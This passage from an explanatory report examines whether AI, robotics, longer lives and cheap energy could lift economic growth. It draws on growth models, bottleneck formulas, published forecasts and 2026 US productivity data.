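Still, longer careers mainly give the workforce a one-time increase. Imagine a country where a million people are born each year, live to 80 and work for 40 years. It has 80 million people and 40 million workers. If healthy life and careers both lengthen by 20 years, the workforce grows by a million a year for two decades, or about 2 per cent a year, and then stops at 60 million. The population rises to 100 million, so 60 per cent of people work instead of 50 per cent, and income per person is about 20 per cent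 higher. If people instead spent the extra 20 years in retirement, only 40 per cent would work, and income per person would be about 20 per cent lower.

The country would also have 50 per cent more researchers, which, with β at 3, would eventually raise technology about 14 per cent above its old path. Even abolishing ageing would not keep growth high. If nobody in the original country ever retired or died, the workforce would grow by 2.5 per cent in the first year but by only 0.7 per cent a year after a century, because a million newcomers a year would be joining an ever larger workforce.

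In the very long run, the effect of longer lives on births could matter more than their effect on careers. Much longer lives would postpone the end of research in Jones's "Empty Planet" scenario, and a population that never aged might have time to find many more ideas. People who stayed fertile for longer might also have more children, or they might have the same number later, which would temporarily reduce births.

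Long careers could slow the turnover of ideas. In 2019 Pierre Azoulay and colleagues found that when a leading scientist in biology or medicine died early, the scientist's collaborators published less in the field and outsiders published more. The outsiders' papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. If leading scientists stayed in charge for 60 years, newcomers might have to wait longer to enter their fields. This problem seems manageable, since universities could limit how long anyone runs a department or controls its grants. It is also probably smaller than the benefit of keeping 50% more researchers.

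The larger doubt is whether anyone can slow human ageing. In experiments published in 2009, the drug rapamycin lengthened the lives of mice by 9 to 14 per cent, even when treatment started late in life. Testing whether a drug does the same for people could take decades.

### Cheap energy

The United States spends roughly 6 per cent of GDP on energy. If the price of energy halved and people used the same amount, they would save 3 per cent of GDP. Spread over 20 years, that gain would add about 0.15 percentage points a year to growth, after which growth would return to its old rate.

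Fusion would probably do less than that, because it would mainly produce electricity, and generation is only about 2 per cent of GDP in Britain. Its fuel would be cheap, but fuel is a small part of the cost of existing nuclear power. Most of the money goes on building the plant, and a fusion reactor may be harder to build. In December 2022 an American experiment got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from fuel that its lasers had hit with 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers drew about 300 megajoules from the grid.

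Solar power is much further along. Electricity from new solar farms became about 90 per cent cheaper between 2009 and 2019, though storage and power lines add to the cost. So far, the fall in price has produced no visible change in income growth. Oil prices roughly halved in 1986 and again in 2014–15, and neither drop led to a lasting rise in growth.

The history of coal suggests that cheap energy could have a larger effect. Clark and Jacks's low estimate of coal's value to Britain starts from known uses, but cheap coal also encouraged people to develop new ones, such as steam engines and railways. An observer in 1700 who multiplied the saving on firewood by its share of costs would have missed most of this.

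The table shows how much the rise in output from a lower energy price depends on new uses for energy. It covers three successive halvings of the price, starting with energy at 6 per cent of costs.

| Response to cheaper energy | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use no more of it | 3.1% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Use rises enough to keep its share of costs at 6% | 4.2% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
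| Energy easily replaces other inputs (elasticity of substitution of 2) | 6% | 11% | 20% |

In the last row, energy's share of costs rises to about a third. People might use cheap energy to desalinate seawater, grow food indoors or make fuel from carbon dioxide. It would also help machines multiply if they could already do most work.

But that row is hard to reconcile with recent experience. American energy use per person stopped growing in the 1970s, about when productivity slowed, and the writer J. Storrs Hall has argued that scarce energy helped cause the slowdown. Yet by 1998 oil cost little more, after inflation, than before the 1973 crisis, and energy use per person did not return to its earlier growth. Coal relieved a shortage of land that was holding back an economy based on crops and wood. Today the scarcest inputs are people's time and new ideas, and cheaper electricity replaces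 little of either. Cheap energy is therefore much more likely to raise the level of output moderately than to raise its long-run growth rate, unless other technologies first make energy the main limit on output.

### The candidates compared

| Candidate | Limit it would remove | Likely effect on growth | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Supply of mental work, including research | Large rise in level; faster or accelerating growth if it can do nearly all research | Experiments and physical tasks may stay slow |
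| Self-expanding robotic industry | Supply of physical work | Very fast growth until land or heat limits it | Robots still lack skill |
| Molecular manufacturing | Time needed to build and copy machines | As for robots, possibly faster | Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler |
| Brain emulation | Supply of human minds | Similar to AI | Missing brain data; AI will probably come first |
| Human enhancement | Ability of researchers | Small rise in growth while gains continue | Weak prediction and a delay of decades |
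| Longer healthy lives | Length of careers | One-time gain over decades | No proven way to slow human ageing |
| Cheap energy | Cost of heat and power | One-time gain of a few per cent, more with new uses | Small share of costs |

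## What could hold growth down even with very capable machines

Each of these technologies would make some kinds of work very cheap and leave others much as they are. An AI can draft a contract in seconds, but somebody still has to persuade the other side to sign it. How much growth could rise therefore depends on how heavily the economy relies on the work that stays slow or scarce, which economists call a bottleneck.

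### A formula for bottlenecks

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one task can replace another. If it is above one, plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another. If it is below one, the scarce task limits output. At an elasticity of one half, the formula is simple:

Output = 1 ÷ (a/X + (1 − a)/L)

Here X is the output of the tasks that machines do, L is the amount of human work, and a is the weight of the machines' tasks, which equals their initial share of costs. If X and L both start at 1, total output also starts at 1. In the table, L stays at 1 while X grows.

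| Machines' output (X) | Total output if a = 0.5 | Total output if a = 0.9 | Machines' share of income if a = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 47% |
| 100 | 1.98 | 9.2 | 8% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 9.9 | 1% |
| No limit | 2 | 10 | 0% |

As X grows, a/X shrinks towards zero and output approaches 1 ÷ (1 − a). That limit is ten times the starting level if a is 0.9, but only twice if a is 0.5. The machines' share of income falls towards zero because their work becomes so cheap that people spend nearly all their money on everything else.

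A fixed ceiling on output rules out a lasting increase in growth, but growth could still be very fast before the economy reaches it. An economy that became ten times as large in 20 years would grow by an average of 12 per cent a year, compared with 3.5 per cent for one that only doubled.

### Jones's weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) describes slow, essential tasks, such as deciding which hypothesis to test, as "weak links". He thinks it "distinctly possible" that AI will speed up growth, but only after machines have taken over the vast majority of these tasks.

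Jones gave another example in a May 2026 talk with the same title. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more, because reading scans is only part of the job.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed. If those tasks make up a share s of costs, and σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, then:

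New output ÷ old output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

The table gives the new level of output, with the old level as 1.

| Share of costs | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.005 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| One third | 1.11 | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| One half | 1.19 | 1.35 | 2 | 8 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

Software is about 2 per cent of American GDP, so if the elasticity of substitution between software and other inputs is one half, unlimited free software would make the country only about 2 per cent richer. Jones and Tonetti assume that mental work accounts for a third of GDP. At their preferred elasticity of 0.3, perfectly automating all of it would raise GDP by 19 per cent. Conversable Economist reports the same 19 per cent gain from Jones's essay for replacing half of all inputs, which is consistent with an elasticity of 0.2.

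These small gains depend on nothing else changing. Suppose everyone who used to do mental work moved into the remaining jobs, doubling the number of people in them, and did the work as well as those already there. With the same elasticity, GDP would then rise by about 48 per cent instead of 19, and by about 140 per cent once firms had also doubled the machines and buildings used for the remaining work. Retraining and construction on that scale would take many years, but 19 per cent underestimates the final gain.

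The elasticity matters even more. If machines did 90 per cent of the work perfectly, output would nearly triple at an elasticity of 0.3, but it would rise a thousandfold at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for the elasticity between capital and labour. But economists have observed only ordinary price changes, and nobody knows how far people would reorganize production if a third of it became free.

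### Simulations of gradual automation

Jones and Tonetti also estimate how much automation contributed to past growth. They asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks in American industries and to judge how far machines had taken over each task at different dates. By these estimates, machines did 33 per cent of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. If machines had taken over no new tasks after 1950, at least 87 per cent of the growth in total factor productivity since then would not have happened.

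The researchers used ChatGPT to measure how fast machines took over tasks, an approach they themselves call "heroic". In their main estimate, machines improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers did at theirs. If machines actually took over tasks at half the measured rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation helps people find new ideas, and those ideas make further automation possible. In the slow version, machines keep improving at the pace they have across American business. Growth rises only to 2.5 per cent a year by 2075, and in 2060 people are 13 per cent richer than they would have been on the old trend. In the fast version, machines everywhere improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. In Jones's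 more recent figures, it reaches 13 per cent.

The fast version begins in 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent a year, about twice the normal American rate, so actual growth is already below its path. It is more useful as an estimate of how long the process might take. Even if progress everywhere were as fast as in computers, growth would take about 20 years to approach 10 per cent, and income would become infinite only after almost 40 years. Income would never become infinite if people always had to do some essential tasks.

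The slow version also leads to very fast growth, at 19 per cent a year, but only after centuries. That figure comes from Φ (phi), which measures how strongly extra output leads to still more output through ideas and automation. If Φ is below one, long-run growth per person equals population growth × Φ ÷ (1 − Φ). With a population growing by 1 per cent a year, a Φ of 0.95 gives 19 per cent and a Φ of 0.9 gives 9 per cent. If Φ is above one, growth explodes. ChatGPT's guesses about the history of automation are much too rough to distinguish between these values.

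The forecast for the next few decades depends less on whether machines ever take over every task. Jones and Tonetti ran the slow version with three assumptions about the last few tasks: machines eventually do all of them, people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, or the human share shrinks forever without reaching zero. The three paths look the same for 75 years. Over that period, growth depends mainly on how fast machines take over tasks in general.

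### Outrunning the bottlenecks

The ceiling in the simple formula rises as machines take over more tasks. If a goes from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the ceiling goes from 2 to 10 to 100. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) reports that in the 2026 model by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

By Jones and Tonetti's equations, at an elasticity of 0.3, growth of 30 per cent a year would require the share of tasks left to people to halve about every four years. By ChatGPT's estimates, that share halved about every 40 years between 1950 and 2023. In the fast simulation, it initially halves about every 17 years.

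Another model, built by Epoch AI, predicts much faster growth. Potlogea and Ho found that growth could exceed 20 per cent a year when AI had automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and 30 per cent a year when it had automated 50 to 70 per cent. They consider the model's near-term numbers too aggressive. Such high growth at 30 per cent automation would probably not last unless automation continued. By the simple formula, automating 30 per cent of the work can raise output by at most 43 per cent, or roughly double it if the displaced workers move to other tasks. At 20 per cent growth a year, output would reach those limits in two to four years.

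Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from machines that each did one job. It predicts robots that can do general labour around 2030, and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. By then, it argues, any remaining weak links will mostly be things like energy, so it will no longer matter how badly the economy needs human labour.

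Jones and Tonetti list some jobs that people will probably keep for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these jobs growth requires, arguing that robot software already learns about as well as people do and mainly needs more computing power and data. The logic is sound, but 2030 is doubtful, since most humanoid robots were still in laboratories and showrooms in October 2026. A robot that could rewire one old house after another without help would be much better evidence for this forecast than another high score on a programming test.

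In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey suggests adding digital workers to the model as a separate input, which companies could increase by investing in AI. This could remove the model's main limit on growth, the slow increase in human labour. The change is reasonable for programming and other office work, but digital workers would not relieve a shortage of electricians.

### Moll and Imas's five assumptions

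Moll and Imas accept that an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and that standard growth theory allows double-digit growth. They still consider growth above 10 per cent a year "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. Moll and Imas argue that such growth requires five things at once:

1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
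3. There are buyers for the extra output, and firms invest in order to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy a lot of economic value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

It is easy to overrate a forecast that depends on many conditions. If each of the five had an 80 per cent chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance of all five would be only 33 per cent. The conditions are not independent, however, because AI good enough to automate research would also spread faster through the economy. The fifth is also not strictly necessary. In Erdil and Besiroglu's model, an economy with sufficiently cheap artificial workers can grow by 30 per cent a year without any technological progress.

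The fourth condition, attacks on essential services, follows from the theory of weak links. Suppose one such service, such as the payment system, makes up 5 per cent of costs, and the elasticity of substitution is one half. Making it ten times better would raise output by less than 5 per cent, but an attack that cut it by 90 per cent would reduce output by 31 per cent for as long as the damage lasted. Jones therefore expects some of AI's dangers to arrive sooner than its benefits. Even so, attacks would have to be frequent or very destructive to keep growth low for a decade, because countries can repair their computer systems.

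Moll and Imas chose their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent annual growth partly by asking how much richer people might plausibly be in 15 years. They point out that growth of 16.6 per cent a year would make people 100 times as rich in 30 years. They also suggest that people who work in AI may be generalizing from their own surroundings to the rest of the economy. But a result that seems implausible can still happen, so its apparent implausibility is a reason to check the forecast's assumptions rather than to reject the forecast.

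Moll has also bet against explosive growth, staking $40,000 against William MacAskill's $10,000. Under the terms in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), MacAskill wins if American GDP per person, adjusted for inflation, is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak in any quarter up to the end of 2033. The previous peak must be at least a year old, so a rebound from a recession would not count. Three other people bet a further $250,000 at the same odds. Imas is not a party to the bet.

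The bet shows only that Moll puts the chance of such growth below 20 per cent, the point at which these odds break even. Moll could also win despite being wrong about the baseline. If income per person started growing by 12 per cent a year, it would double in about six years, but MacAskill would still lose because the bet requires 15 per cent growth.

### Slow adoption

AI may do little for output until firms change how they work, as was true of electric motors. According to survey figures in the Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, most companies were still experimenting with AI or running pilots, and about a third had begun to use it more widely.

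Slow adoption can greatly reduce annual growth without reducing the final gain. Suppose AI eventually doubles output. If firms take five years to adopt it, it adds about 15 percentage points to annual growth during that time. If they take ten years, it adds about 7 points, and if they take 30, it adds only about 2.3.

Erdil and Besiroglu reply that delays need not matter much, because they find only a slightly lower growth rate when they assume that investment takes several years to produce working AI systems. But their calculation covers the time it takes to build artificial workers, not the time it takes a hospital to reorganize around them. A better reason to expect faster adoption is that AI might eventually do whole jobs. A firm could then use AI much as it uses a new employee, without redesigning everything first, and new firms that relied on AI from the start could take business from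 old ones.

Driverless cars are a reason not to assume that putting AI to use will be quick. Jones points out that more than 20 years have passed since DARPA, the American military research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless cars. Much of that time went into making the cars reliable, which suggests that some apparent delays in adoption are really delays in developing the technology. To distinguish the two, researchers could measure how long firms take to adopt AI for a task once it can do that task reliably. If that time is falling from years to months, experience with electricity and computers will be a poor basis for predicting how fast AI spreads.

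### Regulation

Governments could ban some uses of AI, limit the training of new models, or require a qualified person to approve each decision. Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that such restrictions could be broad enough and last long enough to prevent explosive growth, because better software and chips would keep making AI cheaper to train. Every government would also be tempted to let its own companies go ahead.

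Restrictions on AI might not hold down world growth for long if even one country doesn't adopt them. Suppose a country with a tenth of the world's output allows AI everywhere and grows by 30 per cent a year, while the others restrict it and grow by 3 per cent. World growth is less than 6 per cent in the first year. But after about nine and a half years, the permissive country produces more than all the others combined.

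In practice, that country would need materials and customers from abroad, and the others could refuse to trade with it. Regulation can also slow growth without any worldwide agreement. If each country requires human doctors, drivers and building inspectors for its own reasons, those jobs remain weak links almost everywhere. Such rules would probably delay growth by years or decades in most places. They would lower the final level of output only if nearly every country kept them after seeing what others had gained by dropping them.

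### Human services and scarce inputs

People may also want some things only from other people. Diane Coyle, writing for the Bennett School of Public Policy, imagines a monk who copies books by hand seeing his first printing press in 1450. At the time, Europe produced perhaps 50,000 manuscripts a year, and within 50 years it was printing millions of books. Printing now makes up 0.5 per cent of British GDP, though the monk might have expected it to become the main source of growth. Coyle expects cheap AI to also become a small part of the economy, with more of the economy's value coming from human relationships and handmade things.

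The shift in spending that Baumol described could then greatly reduce measured growth. If the output of machine-made goods grows by 30 per cent a year and human services do not improve, the economy grows by about 15 per cent a year when people spend half their money on each. When human services take 90 per cent of spending, it grows by only about 3 per cent.

Erdil and Besiroglu think this objection underestimates AI that could flexibly replace people across a wide range of tasks. People would also have to keep preferring human work when it is much more expensive. Many would pay to watch human athletes or to have a human nurse, but far fewer would pay 50 times as much for tax advice just because a person gave it. A preference for human company would do little to slow the production of steel, medicines or robots. It would mainly make GDP a poorer guide to how much machines could produce.

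The clearest evidence would come from services in which a machine is as good as a person and much cheaper. If most customers still chose the person, their preference would limit GDP growth. It is too early to judge from most of today's services, because the machines are usually still worse at part of the job.

Scarce land and raw materials would limit what machines could make, whatever people preferred. If these inputs account for 5 per cent of costs and their supply never increases, output can rise at most 20-fold when the elasticity of substitution between them and other inputs is 0.5, but only 3.6-fold when it is 0.3. Over 20 years, those gains would average about 16 and 7 per cent a year. Scarce inputs would therefore leave room for very fast growth at the higher elasticity, as Erdil and Besiroglu argue, but not at the lower one. Better technology would raise both limits, for instance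 by increasing the food grown in each field.

### Research that becomes less ambitious

Bazzichi and colleagues describe how AI could hold back research. A company that makes a discovery profits from it until a competitor finds something better. AI makes ambitious discoveries easier, but it also helps competitors, so each discovery stays profitable for less time. In their model, a little automation encourages companies to combine ideas from distant fields, but beyond a certain point, more automation can push them towards small, safe improvements.

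Knowledge may still grow faster in that case, because the small improvements arrive more often, but its growth can also slow down. Bazzichi and colleagues cite some early evidence of narrower research. In a 2026 study of scientific papers, scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who did not, while the range of topics shrank by almost 5 per cent. Scientists who already published a lot may have been quicker to take up AI, so AI may not have caused the whole difference in output. A slightly narrower range of topics also seems worth accepting for much more research, unless the missing topics are the ones that lead to new fields.

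### Weak demand

If machines replace workers, the workers may no longer be able to buy what the machines produce. In an economy with an output of 100, suppose workers earn 60 and spend 90 per cent of it, while owners of capital earn 40 and spend 60 per cent. Together they consume 78, so firms must invest 22 for all the output to be sold. If automation moves 20 of income from workers to owners, consumption falls to 72. Unless firms raise their investment to 28, some of the output will go unsold and they will cut production.

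Imas concludes in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* that output would fall only under extreme assumptions. Under milder ones, lost wages could still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Imas suggests a public investment fund that gives everyone a share of the income from capital, as the Alaska Permanent Fund already does on a small scale. Imas thinks this would keep demand strong without discouraging investment, whereas a tax on AI companies might discourage it.

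The same shift in income could instead speed up growth if the owners' extra savings paid for more machines. Erdil and Besiroglu add that people who expect to be much richer soon may save less. So the outcome depends on whether firms want to invest. They probably would if a robot could pay for itself within months, and central banks could encourage investment by cutting interest rates.

Weak demand is more likely to delay growth than to lower its final level, although the delay could last for years if the shift is badly managed. Weak demand would also be fairly easy to recognize, because factories would stand idle, prices would rise slowly or fall, and interest rates would be low. If growth were instead limited by a shortage of machines and construction workers, firms would compete to borrow and build, and interest rates would be high.

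## How a new break would show, and what data and forecasts say

If a new technology raised growth by as many percentage points as the Industrial Revolution did, the change would be hard to see at first, because growth in ordinary years often differs from its average by more than a percentage point.

### How many years of data a break needs

Suppose growth has averaged 2 per cent a year, with a standard deviation of two points. An average over several years is less variable than a single year. Its standard error, which measures how far it typically strays by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. That is one point after four years and half a point after 16. Statisticians usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance. Therefore:

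Years needed = (2 × standard deviation ÷ rise in growth)²

| Growth rises from 2% to | Years needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 64 |
| 3% | 16 |
| 4% | 4 |
| 4.5% | about 3 |
| 6% | 1 |
| 15% | 1 (the first year is already 6.5 standard deviations above average) |

Growth at Moll and Imas's baseline of 4 to 5 per cent would therefore stand out within a few years, while a rise to 3 per cent could take a generation to confirm. Even the 16-year estimate is optimistic, because by then the measured average has only an even chance of passing the threshold. An 80 per cent chance takes about 32 years. Economists also have to estimate the old average, and if they use 50 years of data for that, the 16 years become about 24.

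The formula can detect faster growth, but not whether it will last. A level effect that takes ten years to arrive looks like a growth break until the ten years are over. Growth of 15 per cent would be obvious almost at once, but people could still argue for years about whether it was permanent.

### American growth in 2026

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent between July and September 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the previous quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept growing at the quarter's pace, so it grew by about 1.1 per cent in those three months.

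One good quarter is almost no evidence of a new trend, because quarterly growth rates vary widely. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports rates of 0.1 per cent at the start of 2025, 4 per cent in the next quarter and 0.2 per cent at the end of the year. Statisticians had put the latest figure at 3.4 per cent a month earlier. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) compares that first estimate with an average of 3.1 per cent since 1947.

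Output per hour shows a clearer improvement. It rose by 2.4 per cent in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Since the end of 2019 it has grown by 2.3 per cent a year, compared with 1.5 per cent between 2007 and 2019. But the average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent, so productivity growth has only returned to about its long-run average. The recent period also begins three years before the release of ChatGPT, so AI cannot explain all of the pickup.

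In *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, Li (2026), an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, splits the rise in American productivity growth into its sources. Output per hour in American business grew by 2.5 per cent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, one percentage point faster than between 2005 and 2022. Total factor productivity, the part that best reflects technology, grew by 0.7 per cent a year, up from 0.5, which accounts for about a fifth of the acceleration. During the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, total factor productivity grew by 2 per cent a year.

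More than half of the acceleration came from extra investment and from higher utilization, which means using the same people and machines more intensively. If a café fills its empty tables with the same staff, output per hour rises even though its methods haven't improved. The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series subtracts an estimate of the effect of utilization. In the year to mid-2026, total factor productivity rose by 1.1 per cent before this adjustment and fell by 0.4 per cent after it.

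That fall does not mean technology got worse. Economists cannot directly observe how hard people and machines are working, so they infer it from other data, such as changes in working hours. The adjusted series fell at an annual rate of more than 2 per cent in each of the first two quarters of 2026, and it is hardly believable that American technology declined that fast. The figures also stop before the strong third quarter. They are good evidence that AI had not yet caused a large, economy-wide rise in productivity, but they could easily miss a gain of a few tenths of a percentage point.

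Frey suggests that checking AI's work uses up much of the time that AI saves. In one large study, an AI assistant made customer-support workers about 14 per cent more productive, partly because their tasks were standardized and the results were easy to judge. In a trial with early 2025 tools, experienced programmers working on their own projects took about 19 per cent longer when they could use AI. That trial is now a poor guide because AI has since become far better at programming. The need for checking is more durable, because a law firm is still responsible for a false citation even if its AI rarely invents one.

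### Building data centres and benefiting from them

AI can raise GDP before it makes anyone more productive, because companies spend so much on it. Rainey's *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (2026) gives first estimates for the third quarter, when American business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7 per cent and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4 per cent.

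Much of this equipment comes from abroad. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on imported chips, investment rises by $100 million but American GDP rises by only $30 million. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) finds that in the third quarter, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added. The comparison leaves out construction of the data centres and their power stations, which mostly happens in the United States.

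Spending also has to keep rising to keep adding to growth. If data centres go from 1 to 2 per cent of GDP in a year and need no imports, they add a percentage point to that year's growth, but nothing the following year if they stay at 2 per cent. A construction boom could therefore raise GDP growth for several years and then stop, as spending on computers did after 2000. Meanwhile, the boom competes with other uses of money and labour. Home building shrank in the third quarter, and Philip Jefferson, vice chair of the Federal Reserve, said in November that AI construction was pushing up inflation, while any relief from higher productivity would come only "in the future" (Schneider, 2026, *Fed's Jefferson says AI boosting inflation, productivity impact possible 'in the future'*).

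Researchers can look for gains from AI in the industries that use it most. Li compared each industry's contribution to productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 with its contribution between 2006 and 2019. Among the four industries where American firms use AI most, professional services contributed more than before, but information, finance and education did not. This comparison is more informative than total GDP, which a building boom can raise even if firms have not found better ways of working. It could still miss improvements in services such as education, whose output statisticians measure badly, and firms may have used AI for too short a time for gains to appear. The San Francisco Fed's *The AI Moment?* notes that most economy-wide studies have found limited evidence of an effect.

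In *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), San Francisco Fed economists Hamza Abdelrahman and Andrew Foerster tried to estimate whether the trend in productivity growth has changed. Their statistical model assumes that productivity growth switches between long periods of high and low growth, and calculates the probability of being in each. They put the probability of a high-growth period at the end of 2025 at 57 per cent using output per hour, but only 21 per cent using total factor productivity.

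They also ran the model on data that stopped in 1997, two years into the computer boom. The result was similarly unclear, though output per hour again gave a more optimistic result. The boom looks obvious in the full record partly because the model can use later data. This is a good reason not to treat today's mixed figures as proof that nothing has changed. But this is only one precedent, and even a clear signal would only mean that growth resembled the late 1990s surge, which lasted about ten years.

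### One formula, very different forecasts

Because the data are so slow to settle the question, economists also try to predict AI's effect from the work it can do. Acemoglu used a version of the cost-share rule:

Productivity gain = share of tasks AI could help with × share of those worth automating × cost saving × labour's share of output

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put different numbers into the same formula and got an answer ten times as large. The Anthropic scenarios for 2030 by Korinek, Jones and colleagues use a similar formula. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists all the inputs. The table shows the share of all work AI would affect, which is the product of the first two inputs.

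| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Modest scenario | Substantial scenario | Extreme scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI could help with | 20% | 60% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those where firms use it | 23% | 50% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work affected | 4.6% | 30% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Saving on that work | 27% | 40% | 26% | 36% | 55% |
| Total productivity gain | 0.7% | 6.8% | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
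| Years to achieve it | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Gain per year (points) | 0.07 | 0.68 | 0.12 | 0.51 | 2.10 |

The tenfold gap between Acemoglu's forecast and Aghion and Bunel's comes from several assumptions. Aghion and Bunel assume three times as many suitable tasks, about twice as much use of AI on those tasks, and 50% larger savings. If Acemoglu had adopted only their figure for suitable tasks, the forecast would have been 0.2 percentage points a year. The modest scenario has almost the same total gain as Acemoglu's forecast but reaches it in six years instead of ten, which makes the yearly figure look much larger.

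The inputs to these estimates go out of date quickly. Acemoglu's 23 per cent comes from a study of computer vision, a different kind of AI from the models that now write programs and reports. According to Cunningham (2025) in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Acemoglu thought even the main estimate might be too high, because early experiments had covered tasks that are easy to learn. Aghion and Bunel checked their result against history, estimating that AI would add 0.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth if it matched the computer boom in the United States, and 1.3 if it matched the spread of electricity in Europe in the 1920s.

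No choice of inputs would make the formula predict explosive growth. Even if AI did every task at no cost, Aghion and Bunel's version would give a total gain of 57 per cent, or 4.6 per cent a year over ten years. The formula counts savings on today's work but leaves out new products and faster research, the main reasons some people expect much higher growth. A low estimate is reasonable evidence about how much a given AI system will save on existing work, but very weak evidence against a growth explosion.

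### What the Anthropic scenarios assume

The scenarios, published in September 2026, also describe what AI can do. In the modest scenario, AI has about as much effect as the Internet did. In the substantial scenario, according to i-SCOOP, AI can do half of all knowledge work by 2030, most of it without supervision, but people still do the majority because firms are slow to adopt AI. In the extreme scenario, AI is better than people at the vast majority of knowledge work and can do nearly all of that work autonomously.

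The State of AI gives the resulting GDP gains as 1.6, 8.3 and 32.4 per cent, more than twice the productivity gains in the table. Extra investment by firms would normally bring the GDP gains to only about one and a half times the productivity gains. The GDP figures must therefore depend on further assumptions in the full model, so a reader can accept the four inputs in the table without accepting the GDP figures.

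The model is most useful for showing what has to happen by 2030 for growth to reach 15 per cent. In the extreme scenario, firms would have to be using AI in about 30 per cent of all work in the economy, at less than half the previous cost. Data on use and cost could show whether the economy is on that path well before growth statistics do. The scenarios give no reason to think one path is more likely than another.

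### Fourteen forecasts in two groups

Cunningham's collection contains 14 forecasts, published between 2023 and 2025, of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Twelve of them lie between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points, and the other two are 18 and 30 points.

The agreement among the twelve forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because several reuse one another's inputs. An International Monetary Fund forecast for Europe uses Acemoglu's method and nearly the same three numbers. A European Central Bank forecast also uses his method, and one from the University of Pennsylvania uses the same 23 per cent figure. The Bank for International Settlements assumed an extra 1.5 percentage points of productivity growth, based partly on two of the other forecasts.

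The forecasts also mix level effects with growth effects. The University of Pennsylvania's forecast is mostly a level effect. AI's contribution to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades to about 0.04 points, leaving GDP 3.7 per cent higher by 2075. Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek assumed in 2023 that AI would make mental work, which they put at 60 per cent of the economy, 30 per cent more productive. This gives a one-time gain of 18 per cent, spread over ten years. They then added a lasting percentage point of annual growth from faster innovation. Their total of 2.8 points a year would fall to one after a decade. That remaining point would be a growth break about as large as Britain's, but it is also the least certain part of the forecast, because they assumed it rather than deriving it from data.

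The two high forecasts assume that machines take over all or most work. Korinek and Donghyun Suh got 18 per cent growth from a model in which AI can do every task within 20 years and wages fall by about 85 per cent. The 30 per cent forecast comes from the Epoch AI model that Potlogea and Ho discuss. Its lead author, Ege Erdil, said he did not personally expect US growth to average 30 per cent over the next ten years. The model calculates what an ideal planner would do, which in 2025 was to invest about $25 trillion in AI, nearly a year's American GDP. Actual spending was a tiny fraction of that, so the model's dates are probably too early even if the rest is right.

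In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) say that high and low forecasts differ largely because AI researchers expect machines that can do almost any mental task, while most economists do not. The low forecasts consider only recent models.

A survey involving the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that this is only part of the explanation. Conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, it covered economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, the public and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record of predicting events. *Economists expect AI to lift growth, but not transform it* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that the average economist gave a 61 per cent chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. Yet most experts did not expect AI to transform the economy in the near term. Many economists evidently doubt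 that capable machines would lead to fast growth, for reasons such as bottlenecks and slow adoption.

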